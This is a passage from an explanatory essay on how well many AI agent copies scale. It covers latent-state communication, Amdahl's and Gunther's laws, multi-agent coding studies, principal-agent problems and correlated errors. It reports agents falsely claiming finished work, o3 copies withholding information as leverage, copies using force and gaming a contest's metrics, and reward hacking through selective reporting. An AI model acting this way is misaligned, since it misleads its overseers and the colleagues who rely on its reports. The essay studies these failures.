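The same researchers also gave the sender facts that the receiver could not know, such as which of four made-up names went with a made-up word. When the cache contained the answer, copies of Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. They got 23 to 25 percent with a cache that did not contain it, about what guessing would give. Copies of one model can therefore pass on facts this way, but putting the facts in the receiver's prompt as ordinary text also gave 100 percent.

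Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, found that content mattered more in some cases. On harder math problems, the cache raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B by 15 points. A cache from another problem still gave 8.3 of those points, so the other 6.7 came from having the content for the right problem. With Qwen3-8B, most of the gain came from having any cache at all. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how much the agents communicated.

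*Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (Deng, Liu and Zhu, 2026) shows the advantage of identical weights most clearly. In its experiment, one agent read a passage and another got it with the answer blanked out. The second agent answered 18 percent of the questions without help and 66.5 percent with the full passage. When it could consult the cache of a copy that had read the full passage, it answered 55.5 percent without training and 69.5 percent after the researchers trained a small adapter, about as good as reading the passage itself. With a cache from a different family of models, it never got above 8 percent. The adapter stopped working even with caches 99.3 percent similar to the receiver's own. If firms train specialists from a common model, as Dwarkesh expects, they may lose some of this advantage.

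Training a more elaborate translator can help different models communicate. In *Draft-KV*, Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026) connected Qwen3-8B to a much weaker model. The weaker model then answered 78 percent of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 37 percent alone and 36 percent when given caches from the wrong questions. Their method beat sending the same draft answer as text in 33 of 35 combinations of models and tasks. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) also reports an advantage over text in 33 of 36 combinations where the agents had read different things. In early experiments by Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026), in *Latent Cache Flow*, a translated summary was 8.5 times as fast as text.

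Other results are less favorable to sharing internal states. In *HyLaT* (2026), text alone was slower but slightly more accurate than a mix of text and internal states. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of eighteen methods, concludes that internal states have no general advantage over text and are most useful between compatible agents when reading and writing text takes a lot of computation.

The high-bandwidth claim is therefore true in a limited sense. Copies of small models can pass on facts almost perfectly by sharing their internal states, which saves considerable time. But the experiments mostly involve two to four agents answering short questions, and the gains in accuracy over text are usually small. Kim and colleagues mention direct sharing as a possible way around the overhead they measured, but Deng and colleagues write that every deployed system still uses text. Text also gives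 people a transcript they can read and check, which a cache does not.

Faster transmission would not remove the limit on reading, either. A cache placed in front of the receiver's own cache takes up as many positions in the receiver's context as the text it came from. An agent that received the caches of 999 colleagues' hourly posts would still have to search almost 500,000 tokens for the few that mattered.

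## Dividing the work: tasks with dependent steps

Even copies that communicated perfectly would sometimes have to wait for each other, because many steps in a job need the result of an earlier one. Brooks gave this as his third reason why adding workers doesn't shorten a project proportionally, and the waiting depends more on the job than on the workers.

Programmers draw the order of steps as a task graph, in which an arrow runs from each step to those that need its output. UT Austin's *Parallel subagents*, a set of course slides, has an example with six steps. An agent first decides how the parts of a program will connect. Three agents can then write the parser (the part that reads the input), the documentation and the speed tests at the same time. The last two steps, done in order, are testing the whole program and releasing it. If every step takes a day, one agent needs six days and three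 agents need four. Adding more agents would not save any more time, because the longest chain of dependent steps has four steps.

Two steps can run at the same time if neither changes anything that the other reads or changes. Working on different files isn't always enough. Two agents editing separate files may produce work that doesn't fit together if both files depend on a date format that no one has settled yet.

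### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl worked out how far extra processors can speed up a program, and the same reasoning applies to people and agents. If n workers can divide a share p of the work evenly, and the rest has to happen one step at a time, then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Suppose a job takes one worker 100 days, and five of those days go to steps that nobody can divide, so p = 0.95. Twenty workers finish the other 95 days' work in 4.75 days and the whole job in 9.75, about ten times as fast as one worker. A thousand workers need just under 5.1 days, about 19.6 times as fast as one worker, and are idle about 98 percent of the time. No number of workers can finish in less than five days, so the speedup never exceeds 20.

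A copy that works ten times as fast as a person would finish the five days of steps in half a day. But a single copy has that advantage too, so it is a reason to want faster copies rather than more copies.

Amdahl's calculation is for a job of fixed size. In 1988 John Gustafson pointed out that people with more processors usually take on bigger jobs. If a thousand workers spend the full 100 days, and five of those still go to steps that nobody can divide, they do 95,000 days of divisible work in the other 95. The speedup is then

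(1 − p) + p × n = 0.05 + 950 = 950.05

Gustafson's result applies when a thousand copies each test a different variant of a design, and Amdahl's applies when they need one particular answer at the end of a chain of steps. Research includes both cases, since some experiments can run side by side and others can't start until an earlier one has finished.

### When more workers produce less

Under Amdahl's law an extra worker never does any harm, so it can't describe what happened to Brooks's late projects. Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, gave a formula that can. He calls it the Universal Scalability Law, and engineers fit it to measurements of computer systems:

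output = n / (1 + s(n − 1) + k·n(n − 1))

Output is measured in multiples of what one worker produces. The first constant, s, is the share of the work that workers have to do one at a time, including time spent waiting for something that only one of them can use at a time. It equals 1 − p in Amdahl's law. The second constant, k, represents the time spent keeping each pair of workers up to date with each other's changes. If k is zero, the formula becomes Amdahl's law. Gunther compared the k term to Brooks's law, with people in place of processors.

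Output is highest when

n = √((1 − s) / k)

With s = 0.05 and k = 0.0001, output peaks at about 97 workers, who produce about 14 times as much as one. A thousand workers produce only 6.6 times as much as one, slightly less than ten workers would. The table also includes a k a hundred times smaller, which might apply to copies that need much less effort than people do to keep up with each other.

| Workers | k = 0 (Amdahl's law) | k = 0.0001 | k = 0.000001 |
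|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 97 | 16.7 | 14.4 | 16.7 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 6.6 | 19.2 |
| 10,000 | 20.0 | 1.0 | 16.6 |

The hundredfold cut in k lets the group grow about ten times larger before output falls, but it raises the highest output only from 14.4 to 19.2, because s still limits it to 20. Cutting s a hundredfold instead, with k left at 0.0001, would raise the highest output to about 49 with only 100 workers. So a group whose coordination came to take almost no time could still gain little if its members spent 5 percent of the work waiting for each other.

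These constants are invented, but output does fall in real computer systems. Holtman and Gunther (2008), in *Getting in the Zone for Successful Scalability*, fitted the law to measurements of WebSphere, IBM's software for running web applications, and got s = 0.18 and k = 0.00047. With those values, throughput peaks at about 42 simultaneous users, where it is only 4.5 times the throughput for one user. In their classification, searching a text in parallel involves neither cost, waiting for a lock on a file raises s, and updating records that others are also updating, as in a reservation system, raises both.

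### Which costs copying can reduce

Copying mainly lowers k, because copies read each other's updates faster and more cheaply than people do. Their limited context windows still keep k above zero in any group whose members have to follow each other's work.

The other constant, s, combines two kinds of waiting. One comes from how people have organized the work, and copies can reduce it. Wilson Lin of Cursor, which makes a code editor, describes an extreme case in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. Cursor's agents claimed tasks in a shared file, which each agent locked while using it so that no two would take the same task. Agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and twenty of them slowed to the output of two or three. Under Amdahl's law, this corresponds to an s between 30 and 47 percent.

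The task itself required none of this waiting. Cursor then divided its agents into planners, which create tasks, and workers, which complete them without communicating with each other. Hundreds of workers could add code to the same project with few conflicts. Cursor also dropped an agent whose job was to check and combine everyone's work, because it held up more work than it helped. These changes clearly reduced s, but nobody can calculate by how much because Lin does not give output at different team sizes.

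The other kind of waiting comes from the order of the steps. Better coordination can't remove it, but sometimes someone can change the task. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic describes 16 agents writing a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. While hundreds of small tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, which was in effect one very large test. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes.

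Carlini solved this with GCC, an established, working compiler. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel then failed to run, the fault had to involve the selected files, so agents with different selections could work on different bugs. Some bugs appeared only when two particular files were compiled together, and finding those took another method. The agents could divide a larger share of the work because a person found a way to split it, not because they got better at coordinating. Splitting it this way required an existing correct compiler, and researchers working on a new problem usually have no such reference.

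### Amdahl's law in teams of up to five

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested whether teams of agents face the same limits as networks of computers. They predicted that teams would gain most on tasks with few dependencies. They also expected members of self-organized teams to send more messages and overwrite more of each other's work, and teams with fixed assignments to be delayed more by one slow member.

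Teams of one to five agents, all running the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2), wrote a library of math functions, analyzed simulated data or produced code for an image. Each job had 20 subtasks, and the researchers varied how many depended on each other. In the most divisible version 18 were independent, in the mixed version ten formed a chain, and in the most sequential version 16 depended on each other. The researchers treated the share of work that could be done in parallel as 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, for which Amdahl's law limits five agents to speedups of 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2.

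In the first experiment, the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance. As predicted, speedups were largest on the most divisible jobs and almost zero on the most sequential ones. On the divisible jobs, GPT-5.2 and Gemini teams fell clearly short of Amdahl's limit, while Claude teams did not differ significantly from it. This suggests that when work was assigned in advance and needed little discussion, the order of the steps accounted for almost all of the limit on Claude teams' speedups.

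In the second experiment, agents chose their own subtasks and talked to each other about them, which removed most of the gain:

| | Assigned in advance | Self-organized |
|---|---|---|
| Median speedup over one agent | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Median number of failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Median extra wait for the slowest agent, per round | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

A typical self-organized team was slower than a single agent. Agents edited the same file at the same time, overwrote teammates' finished code, and started subtasks before the ones they depended on were done. They also spent more rounds talking without finishing anything. The teams' one advantage, as predicted, was that a fast agent could take over work a slow one had not started, but this saved about a second per round.

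Adding agents also increased token use more than speed. On the most sequential tasks, teams with assigned subtasks used on average 5.8 times as many tokens as one agent and finished 1.13 times as fast. In self-organized teams, token use rose with team size, but speed did not.

The results for assigned work probably overstate how well agents would do on real projects. Mieczkowski and colleagues designed the dependencies themselves, so no agent had to work out how to divide the job. A lead agent on a real project would have to use tokens to find the dependencies and would sometimes get them wrong. The study also used at most five agents, so it can't show whether output eventually falls as agents are added, as the Universal Scalability Law predicts. The researchers leave that test to future work.

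### A search that divides easily

Searching for security flaws in software is close to ideal for dividing among many workers, since one agent rarely has to wait for another's findings. In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, 45 agents running Claude Mythos Preview searched 15 open-source software projects. Each had its own virtual machine and the same instructions, and they shared a forum where they could divide up the work and review each other's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were real and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran independent agents that each examined an assigned part of the code.

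Within each project's core code, the communicating team and the independent agents needed a similar number of tokens per flaw. Overall, the team found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, or about 100,000 per flaw, and the independent agents found 21 with 6.5 million, or about 310,000 per flaw. The overall comparison isn't fair because the independent agents could only look in the core code, and about half the team's findings were elsewhere.

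The experiment therefore doesn't separate the benefit of talking from the benefit of being free to look anywhere. Independent agents with the whole codebase to search might have found many of the same flaws. The team's members built tools and came to specialize in particular kinds of flaws, which suggests that communication helped. Anthropic expects this kind of coordination to beat uncoordinated searching in the future. But the team missed nine of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, even with four times the tokens.

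### Building a game together

Anthropic's second experiment used a job whose parts depend on each other. Teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. The agents again had a forum, and they stored the game's code in a shared repository. They changed the shared code by submitting pull requests, which are proposed changes that take effect once someone merges them. Five Claude models took part, in separate teams.

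As teams grew from 10 to 80 agents, they merged a smaller share of their pull requests, and the drop was steep for the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Teams of 80 running these models opened 876 and 980 pull requests and closed few of them. Many conflicted with each other, and the agents abandoned them. These teams did more work as they grew, but little of it ended up in the game.

Newer models merged most of their pull requests even in large teams. Anthropic also measured how much the agents shared code, scoring each agent on each file by the proportion that other agents had written. An agent that wrote 20 lines of a 100-line file scores 80 percent for that file. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview scored low, meaning the typical agent avoided conflicts by keeping almost entirely to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 both worked on shared files and merged most of its changes.

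Having each agent edit only its own files is a sensible way to reduce k, and good managers divide software among people in much the same way. It works as long as the pieces fit together. A game's map, fighting rules and interface have to match, and an agent that never touches the others' files has to trust that they do. We can't tell from Anthropic's result whether the isolated teams made worse games as a result of working this way, because every team's game was bad, with an incomprehensible interface and a speed people couldn't follow. Anthropic blamed the models' poor taste, and neither assigning roles nor appointing one agent as chief executive made much difference. The share of merged changes measures how well agents avoid getting in each other's way, not how much useful work they do.

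### Two agents on the same code

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much worse agents do when they split work that one agent could do alone. Each of its 652 tasks asks for two new features in an existing program. The features are compatible but usually require changes to the same stretch of code. In the solo version, one agent writes both features. In the team version, two agents running the same model each write one, working in separate copies of the code. They can message each other but can't see each other's work. A program then merges their changes, and the team succeeds only if both features pass their tests.

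Teams running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25 percent of the time, about half as often as one agent. In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30 percent with four. If every extra agent brought another feature that had to work, some of this decline would be expected even if each agent remained equally reliable. Two agents that each succeed independently 83 percent of the time would both succeed about 69 percent of the time. Three such agents would all succeed 57 percent of the time and four 47 percent, but the measured rates for three and four agents were lower.

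Messages between agents did not improve the success rate, although some agents spent up to 20 percent of their steps on them. The messages reduced conflicting edits, especially when an agent sent a plan in its first message. However, the agents agreed only on which lines each would edit, not on what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided the lines correctly but never discussed the values their code should use, and the combined program failed.

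The researchers also read 50 failed attempts to find out why they failed. In 42 percent, an agent had information about its partner's work but didn't act on it. For example, one agent was told exactly where its partner would add a piece of code, then proceeded as if that code would not exist. In 32 percent, an agent didn't do what it had said it would do, sometimes after reporting that it had. Its partner had no way to check, because each agent could see only its own copy of the code. Only 26 percent were failures to communicate.

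In the conference version of the study, from October 2026, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human programmers solved nine out of ten tasks, while agents under the same restrictions solved three out of ten. The best models also failed about half the time when each agent could write its own feature alone. So most of the loss came from the agents rather than the tasks, which are divisible, and better agents or better organization could remove it.

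Better organization has already recovered much of the performance lost when two agents share a task. *Relic* (2026) compares three ways of running Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 of the CooperBench tasks. One agent alone solved 26, and two agents working as in the original test solved 13. Two agents in the Relic system, which has no fixed leader, solved 28. That is no real improvement on one agent, so adding a second would be worthwhile only if it saved time.

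*TeamBench* (2026) tested 13 models alone and in teams whose members had separate roles. Sonnet 4.6 solved 20 percentage points more tasks in a team than alone, while Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model in the test, gained only about two points, from 35.6 to 37.8 percent. GPT-5.4 Mini did four points worse in a team. Part of this pattern could be luck, because a model that does badly alone by chance will tend to do better in any second test. But the pattern is consistent with what Kim and colleagues found about tasks that one agent can already do.

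### Brooks's surgical team

To reduce the overhead of dividing work, Brooks suggested organizing programmers like a surgical team, an idea he took from Harlan Mills. A chief programmer designs and writes the critical parts, while specialists handle testing, tools and documents. The product then comes mostly from one mind, and the specialists talk mainly to the chief.

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, applied this to agents. They first had teams of 1 to 32 agents, with roles like architect and engineer, build eight small web applications, such as a library system and a movie-ticket service. The number of tokens used per agent was lowest at about eight agents, which they call the optimal team size, but total tokens rose with every increase in team size. Suppose a job takes 64,000 tokens however many agents work on it, plus 10,000 for each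 agent and 1,000 × n² for coordination among n agents. One agent then uses 75,000 tokens, while eight agents use only 26,000 each but 208,000 together for the same application. Wu and colleagues did not measure quality or completion time in this test, so it doesn't show that eight agents produce more than one.

They then built a surgical team, with a coordinator that divides the job, passes results between specialists and combines them. On five web applications, the team completed 84 percent of the required functions, compared with 51 percent for MetaGPT, an older system with fixed roles, but it used four times as many tokens and almost six times as much time. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, did about as well as the team while working as a single agent. It completed 82 percent of the functions and the team completed 85.7 percent, with about the same number of tokens, but the team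 took a third longer. The applications were only several hundred lines of code each, so there was little work to divide.

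## Whether copies share one goal

Brooks's three reasons why adding workers helps less than expected would apply even to a team in which everybody wanted the project to succeed. Organizations also lose output because their members want other things, such as a promotion, a bigger department or less work. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. The principal is whoever wants something done, such as a company's shareholders, and the agent is the representative, usually a person, who does it for them.

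The problem arises when the agent wants something different from the principal and the principal can't see everything the agent does. The principal can pay for monitoring, such as audits and progress reports, or for incentives, such as bonuses, but some loss usually remains. Working in groups makes the problem worse. If ten researchers share equally in the value of what they produce, one who does extra work worth $100 receives only $10 of it, and in a group of a thousand would receive ten cents.

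### Control loss

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, worked out how such losses build up in a hierarchy. He used α for the share of a subordinate's work that serves the superior's objectives. If an intention passes down through k layers, and each keeps the same share, then

share of effort that serves the top's objectives = α^k

If each of five layers keeps 90 percent of the intended work, about 59 percent (0.9^5) survives. If every boss has ten subordinates, the fifth layer down has 100,000 workers, who do as much of the intended work as 59,000 would if nothing were lost. Adding another layer multiplies the workforce by ten but the intended work by only nine. Williamson concluded that a firm has a best size, which rises with α, the share each layer keeps. A higher α among copies might therefore let one leader run a larger organization.

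Williamson's α includes losses from conflicting objectives as well as from the distorted messages described earlier, which would occur even if everyone had the same objectives. If misunderstanding and conflicting objectives each wasted 5 percent of the work per layer, about 60 percent would still serve the objectives set at the top after five layers. If copies agreed completely on objectives but misunderstood each other as often as people do, the share would be 77 percent.

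### Why copies might not need monitoring

Dwarkesh assumes that a company could fill every job with copies of one mind. The copies would share the original's judgment, so a low-level manager would make the same decisions the chief executive would make in that job. They would also share the original's aims, which he takes to be making profits for the company. No employee would then work toward anything else or misjudge what matters, so the company would have no principal-agent problem among its staff.

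Hadfield and Koh (2025) extend this reasoning to monitoring in *An Economy of AI Agents*. They write that most people dislike work, but that developers could ostensibly design an AI agent's rewards so that it never shirks, and nobody would need to monitor it or enforce a contract.

Even if copies agree with each other, they may not agree with their owner. Dwarkesh expects the principal-agent problem between AI managers and outside shareholders to get worse, since the managers would know everything about the company and the shareholders almost nothing. In Williamson's terms, α might be close to 1 at every link between copies but only 0.9 at the link between the people in charge and the first copy. The organization would then put 90 percent of its effort into what those people wanted, far more than the 59 percent, but all its copies would share the same misdirected aims.

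An employee who leaves to found a rival is an extreme case of conflicting goals. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that AI models would presumably not be tempted to do this. Some economic growth models imply that such loyalty would speed up technology a great deal. His earlier post, *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, explains that innovators in these growth models each need a monopoly to recover their costs, so they keep developing new varieties of product instead of improving existing ones. Automated researchers who coordinated well could avoid that waste. But Trammell finds this account of past growth much less plausible than its main alternative, in which progress on any one product can only go so fast, however many researchers work on it.

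### Same weights, different instructions

The weights give a copy its general dispositions, but its goal at a given moment depends largely on its instructions and context. In an example from the legal analysis *How to Count AIs* (2026), one instance of Claude is told to book a flight to Istanbul and another to book one to Copenhagen. Both might accept any flight, or each might fight for its own destination. Agents that can't tell what their colleagues want will hedge and protect themselves, as people do.

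Two copies can also have different aims despite identical instructions. If an operator tells every copy to maximize its own score, each copy has a different score to raise.

The order of instructions can also affect which one a model follows. In *Position, Role or Label*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave models conflicting instructions and varied only the delivery. When both instructions were in one message, models followed the first 72 to 95 percent of the time, depending on the model. When they were in separate messages, models followed the first only 23 to 63 percent of the time. Models pointed out the conflict or hedged in fewer than 3 percent of their replies. So two copies that read the same contradictory files in different orders could pursue different goals without mentioning the contradiction.

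In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) used the Prisoner's Dilemma to test whether models cooperate with players similar to themselves. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In a typical version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score more if both cooperate than if both defect.

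A copy has a reason to cooperate that a stranger lacks, since its partner will probably reason the same way. Let b be the probability that the partner would follow a switch from cooperating to defecting. The switch then does not pay as long as

3 ≥ b × 1 + (1 − b) × 5

which holds when b is at least one half. An exact copy has b = 1, but Kundu and colleagues point out that this takes the same weights, the same instructions and the same surrounding software, at the same numerical precision. They also proved a limit on how much a group can lose when its members are not quite identical. As a share of the gap between the best and worst payoffs, it is

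1 − b^(n−1)

for n players. With b = 0.99, this allows a loss of 1 percent for two players and 63 percent for a hundred, though games that meet a further technical condition avoid the loss.

In the experiments, all eight recent models defected essentially every time when nobody mentioned similarity. When the researchers told them that the other player was 100 percent similar, six cooperated every time, but GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 still defected. The models that cooperated mostly reasoned that cooperating would benefit them. Cooperation was also much harder to sustain with more than two players.

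Copies that share a goal still have to work out who should do what. According to *Do LLMs Beat Nash* (2026), identical reasoning helped two copies when both had to choose the same action and hurt them when they had to take different roles.

### Three copies with contradictory instructions

In an August 2026 experiment, Anthropic told three copies of one model to rewrite the same piece of software, each in a different programming language. At first, no copy had any indication that the others existed. Each run lasted four hours, and Anthropic did 120 runs for each of several Claude models.

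Copies of every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to work against them. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one copy winning by force or ran out of time without a settlement. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually settled within two hours, though the Mythos models often used force first.

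Many of the truces began when the copies realized that their instructions conflicted and that nobody was being hostile. They explained the conflict, undid the damage and asked a person to step in. In several Mythos 5 runs, the copies held a contest to see which version of the software performed best, and the losers gave up the task their users had given them. The copy that expected to win considered which measures would look neutral but favor it.

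The copies came into conflict despite having identical weights, because each took its goal from its instructions. Every run used three copies of the same model, so the experiment can't show whether shared weights made a truce easier to reach.

Assignments that people write separately can conflict by accident. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026), two Opus 4.8 agents changed the same code without knowing about each other. Each generally passed the tests for its own assignment. Their combined work passed both sets of tests 57 percent of the time when the assignments complemented each other and 16 percent when they contradicted each other.

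### Help that costs nothing

Copies can also fail to help each other when their instructions agree. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative*, put ten copies of one model in a simple simulated company. Each copy always had two tasks, and each task required four pieces of information, most of which other copies held. A public directory listed who had what. Copies could request and send information without penalty, and senders kept what they sent. The researchers told every copy to cooperate and maximize the company's total revenue, but each copy's own revenue came only from the tasks it submitted.

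The best strategy is to ask for everything, answer every request and submit each task as soon as possible. Copies that did this would complete about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. To find out why groups fell short, the researchers also ran versions in which software sent all the requests or all the replies. The table gives output as a share of the maximum for four of the eight models.

| Model | Copies do everything | Automatic requests | Automatic replies |
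|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

OpenAI's o3 did almost perfectly when software answered requests for information, so it understood the job. When copies of o3 had to answer the requests themselves, they withheld or delayed the information. In 39 percent of its private notes, o3 planned to withhold information or use it as leverage, though the simulation had no market. Yadav and colleagues found no such plans in the notes of Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.

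Spelling out the best strategy in three steps doubled GPT-5-mini's output. A bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece of information sent nearly tripled o3's output, but only to half the maximum. These simple changes are the ordinary remedies for a principal-agent problem, and they worked on copies of a single model.

### Working for the score

An agent can also pursue a measure of success instead of success itself, which is called reward hacking. Developers train models partly by rewarding outputs that score well, and the score never captures everything they want. Hadfield and Koh compare this to an employment contract, which can't cover every situation. Because of this gap, they write, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". This weakens the case that developers could make monitoring unnecessary by designing the right rewards.

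Research gives an agent many chances to inflate its score. Suppose a copy is scored on the improvement it reports, and results vary by chance between runs with a standard deviation of one point. The best of 20 runs will on average be almost 1.9 points above the true value, so a copy that reports only its best run can make a useless change look like a substantial improvement. A manager who relied on the reports would then base the next experiments on that change.

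People game their targets too, but in different ways, and some object. Copies with the same training will tend to have the same weakness, so a copy assigned to check the others may have it too. Hadfield and Koh also raise the possibility that AI agents could cheat in ways people can't detect. Copying may therefore reduce the need to guard against laziness while increasing the need for checks by people or by different models.

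### Better models and better instructions

One reply is that these failures come from weak models and poor instructions, and will disappear as both improve. Anthropic's experiment partly supports this, since Mythos 5 almost always reached a truce and the older models often didn't. Yadav and colleagues tested eight models from 2025, and clearer instructions improved the output of all of them.

But stronger models did not consistently cooperate better. Among those eight models, general ability had almost no correlation with output, although eight are too few to rule out a link. Anthropic also concluded that greater capability does not by itself produce good coordination, because more capable models can use force more quickly.

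*CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 600 office and technical tasks in which other agents' reports conflicted with the evidence. For example, a colleague might report that a software update had succeeded while the monitoring screen showed failures. Stronger models checked the evidence, while weaker ones believed the report. But the best model, GPT-6 Astra, met every requirement on only 28.7 percent of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 passed 23.5 percent at low reasoning effort and 25.2 percent at high, a difference that could be due to chance. Even the strongest models failed at more than 58 percent of closing steps, such as releasing a shared file or handing over a task. The tasks were long and many required reading screenshots, so these results suggest carelessness and limited skill more than conflicting goals.

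Better instructions can't fully solve the problem either, because Yadav's copies all had the same clear instruction to maximize total revenue and some still withheld information. No one can write instructions for every situation in a large research project, and people fill the gaps with shared norms. Dwarkesh's premise about shared judgment matters most here, because copies would tend to fill the gaps in the same way. That would reduce conflict among them, but it would serve the owner only if the owner would have made the same choices.

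## Correlated errors: why a thousand copies may count as a few

Copies that fill the gaps in their instructions in the same way also tend to make the same mistakes, because their shared weights contain the knowledge and habits behind those mistakes. Statisticians call mistakes that tend to occur together correlated errors. They matter because organizations rely on second opinions: a colleague reads the draft, a committee votes on the proposal, another laboratory repeats the experiment. A second opinion adds little if the second reader would miss what the first one missed.

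### The effective number of copies

Suppose n copies estimate the same quantity and we average their answers. Part of each copy's error is shared by all the copies, and the rest is its own. Let r be the shared part's fraction of the error variance. This fraction equals the correlation between any two copies' errors, so r is 0 if the copies err independently and 1 if they always make the same error.

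Averaging cancels most of the copies' own errors, since some are too high and others too low, but the common part remains. If one copy's error has a variance of 1, the error of the average has a variance of

r + (1 − r)/n

The average of m independent copies would have a variance of 1/m. The effective number of copies is the m that makes the two equal:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the correlation r between the copies' errors is 0.3, a thousand copies carry as much information as 1,000/(1 + 999 × 0.3), or about 3.3, independent judges. The effective number never exceeds 1/r, however many copies there are. The statistician Leslie Kish published the formula in 1965 for surveys, where a pollster learns less from interviewing ten neighbors than from interviewing ten strangers.

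| Copies | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.26 | 1.11 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.33 | 1.11 |

### The jury theorem and its assumption

The usual argument for large groups of judges goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who proved in 1785 that a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows, if each voter is right more than half the time. If each is right 60 percent of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 75 percent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 percent. The proof assumes that the voters err independently.

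When copies' errors are not independent, the result depends on where the shared errors fall. Take two hypothetical groups in which a copy is right 60 percent of the time on average and the correlation between copies' errors, r, is about 0.09.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Most questions | 90% of questions, each copy right 65% of the time | 80% of questions, each copy right 52.5% of the time |
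| Remaining questions | 10% of questions, each copy right 15% of the time | 20% of questions, each copy right 90% of the time |
| Majority vote of 10,000 copies | right on 90% of questions | right on almost all questions |

A misconception misleads most of Group A's members on one question in ten, and extra voters only make the wrong answer more certain on those questions. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that the error rate of a very large vote equals the share of situations in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. The effective number therefore measures how much information a group holds but does not predict how often a vote will be right.

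### How often copies make the same mistake

The most direct measurement for copies comes from *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026). They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open-weight models to 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. The errors of two copies of the same model had a correlation of 0.91, so thirty copies counted as only 1.1 independent answers. Averaging the answers of thirty copies reduced the error by a median of 1.7 percent. If the copies' errors had been independent and centered on the right answer, averaging would have reduced the error by 74 to 79 percent.

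On any given question, the copies' answers scattered independently around their average, as Condorcet's jury theorem assumes, but the average itself was wrong. All 15 models tended to overestimate quantities below about two million and underestimate larger ones. Three rounds of debate brought a team's answers 93 percent closer together but left the shared error almost unchanged.

Voting among copies can repeatedly produce the same error. In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026), copies of the small model Qwen3.5-9B proposed plans for multi-step tasks, and the most common plan won. In 24 of 25 cases where a wrong plan won one run, the same plan won another run, sometimes even though other copies had proposed a correct one.

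These models are much smaller than the best current ones, and each copy got the same question. Copies on a research project would have different contexts, which could make their errors less alike. But changing only the instructions does not seem to be enough. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, found that telling copies to use different strategies, such as trying small cases or working backwards, did not improve their votes.

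### Whether models from different makers help

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. This shows whether models share misconceptions, but it isn't the r in the formula.

| | First set | Second set |
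|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer | 42% | 60% |
| Expected from random guessing | 13% | 33% |

Coming from the same company raised agreement between models by about seven percentage points on the first set and two on the second, so most of the agreement remained when the models came from different companies. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes. The researchers found the same pattern when 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions.

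Later studies measured r itself for models acting as judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven makers decide whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges counted as 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72 percent of the time, about as often as the best single judge. Nine independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94 percent. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time.

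Kohli estimated that panels of ten people would count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent people on such tasks, so people share errors too, but less. The comparison favors the people somewhat, because the right answer was defined as what most of them had said.

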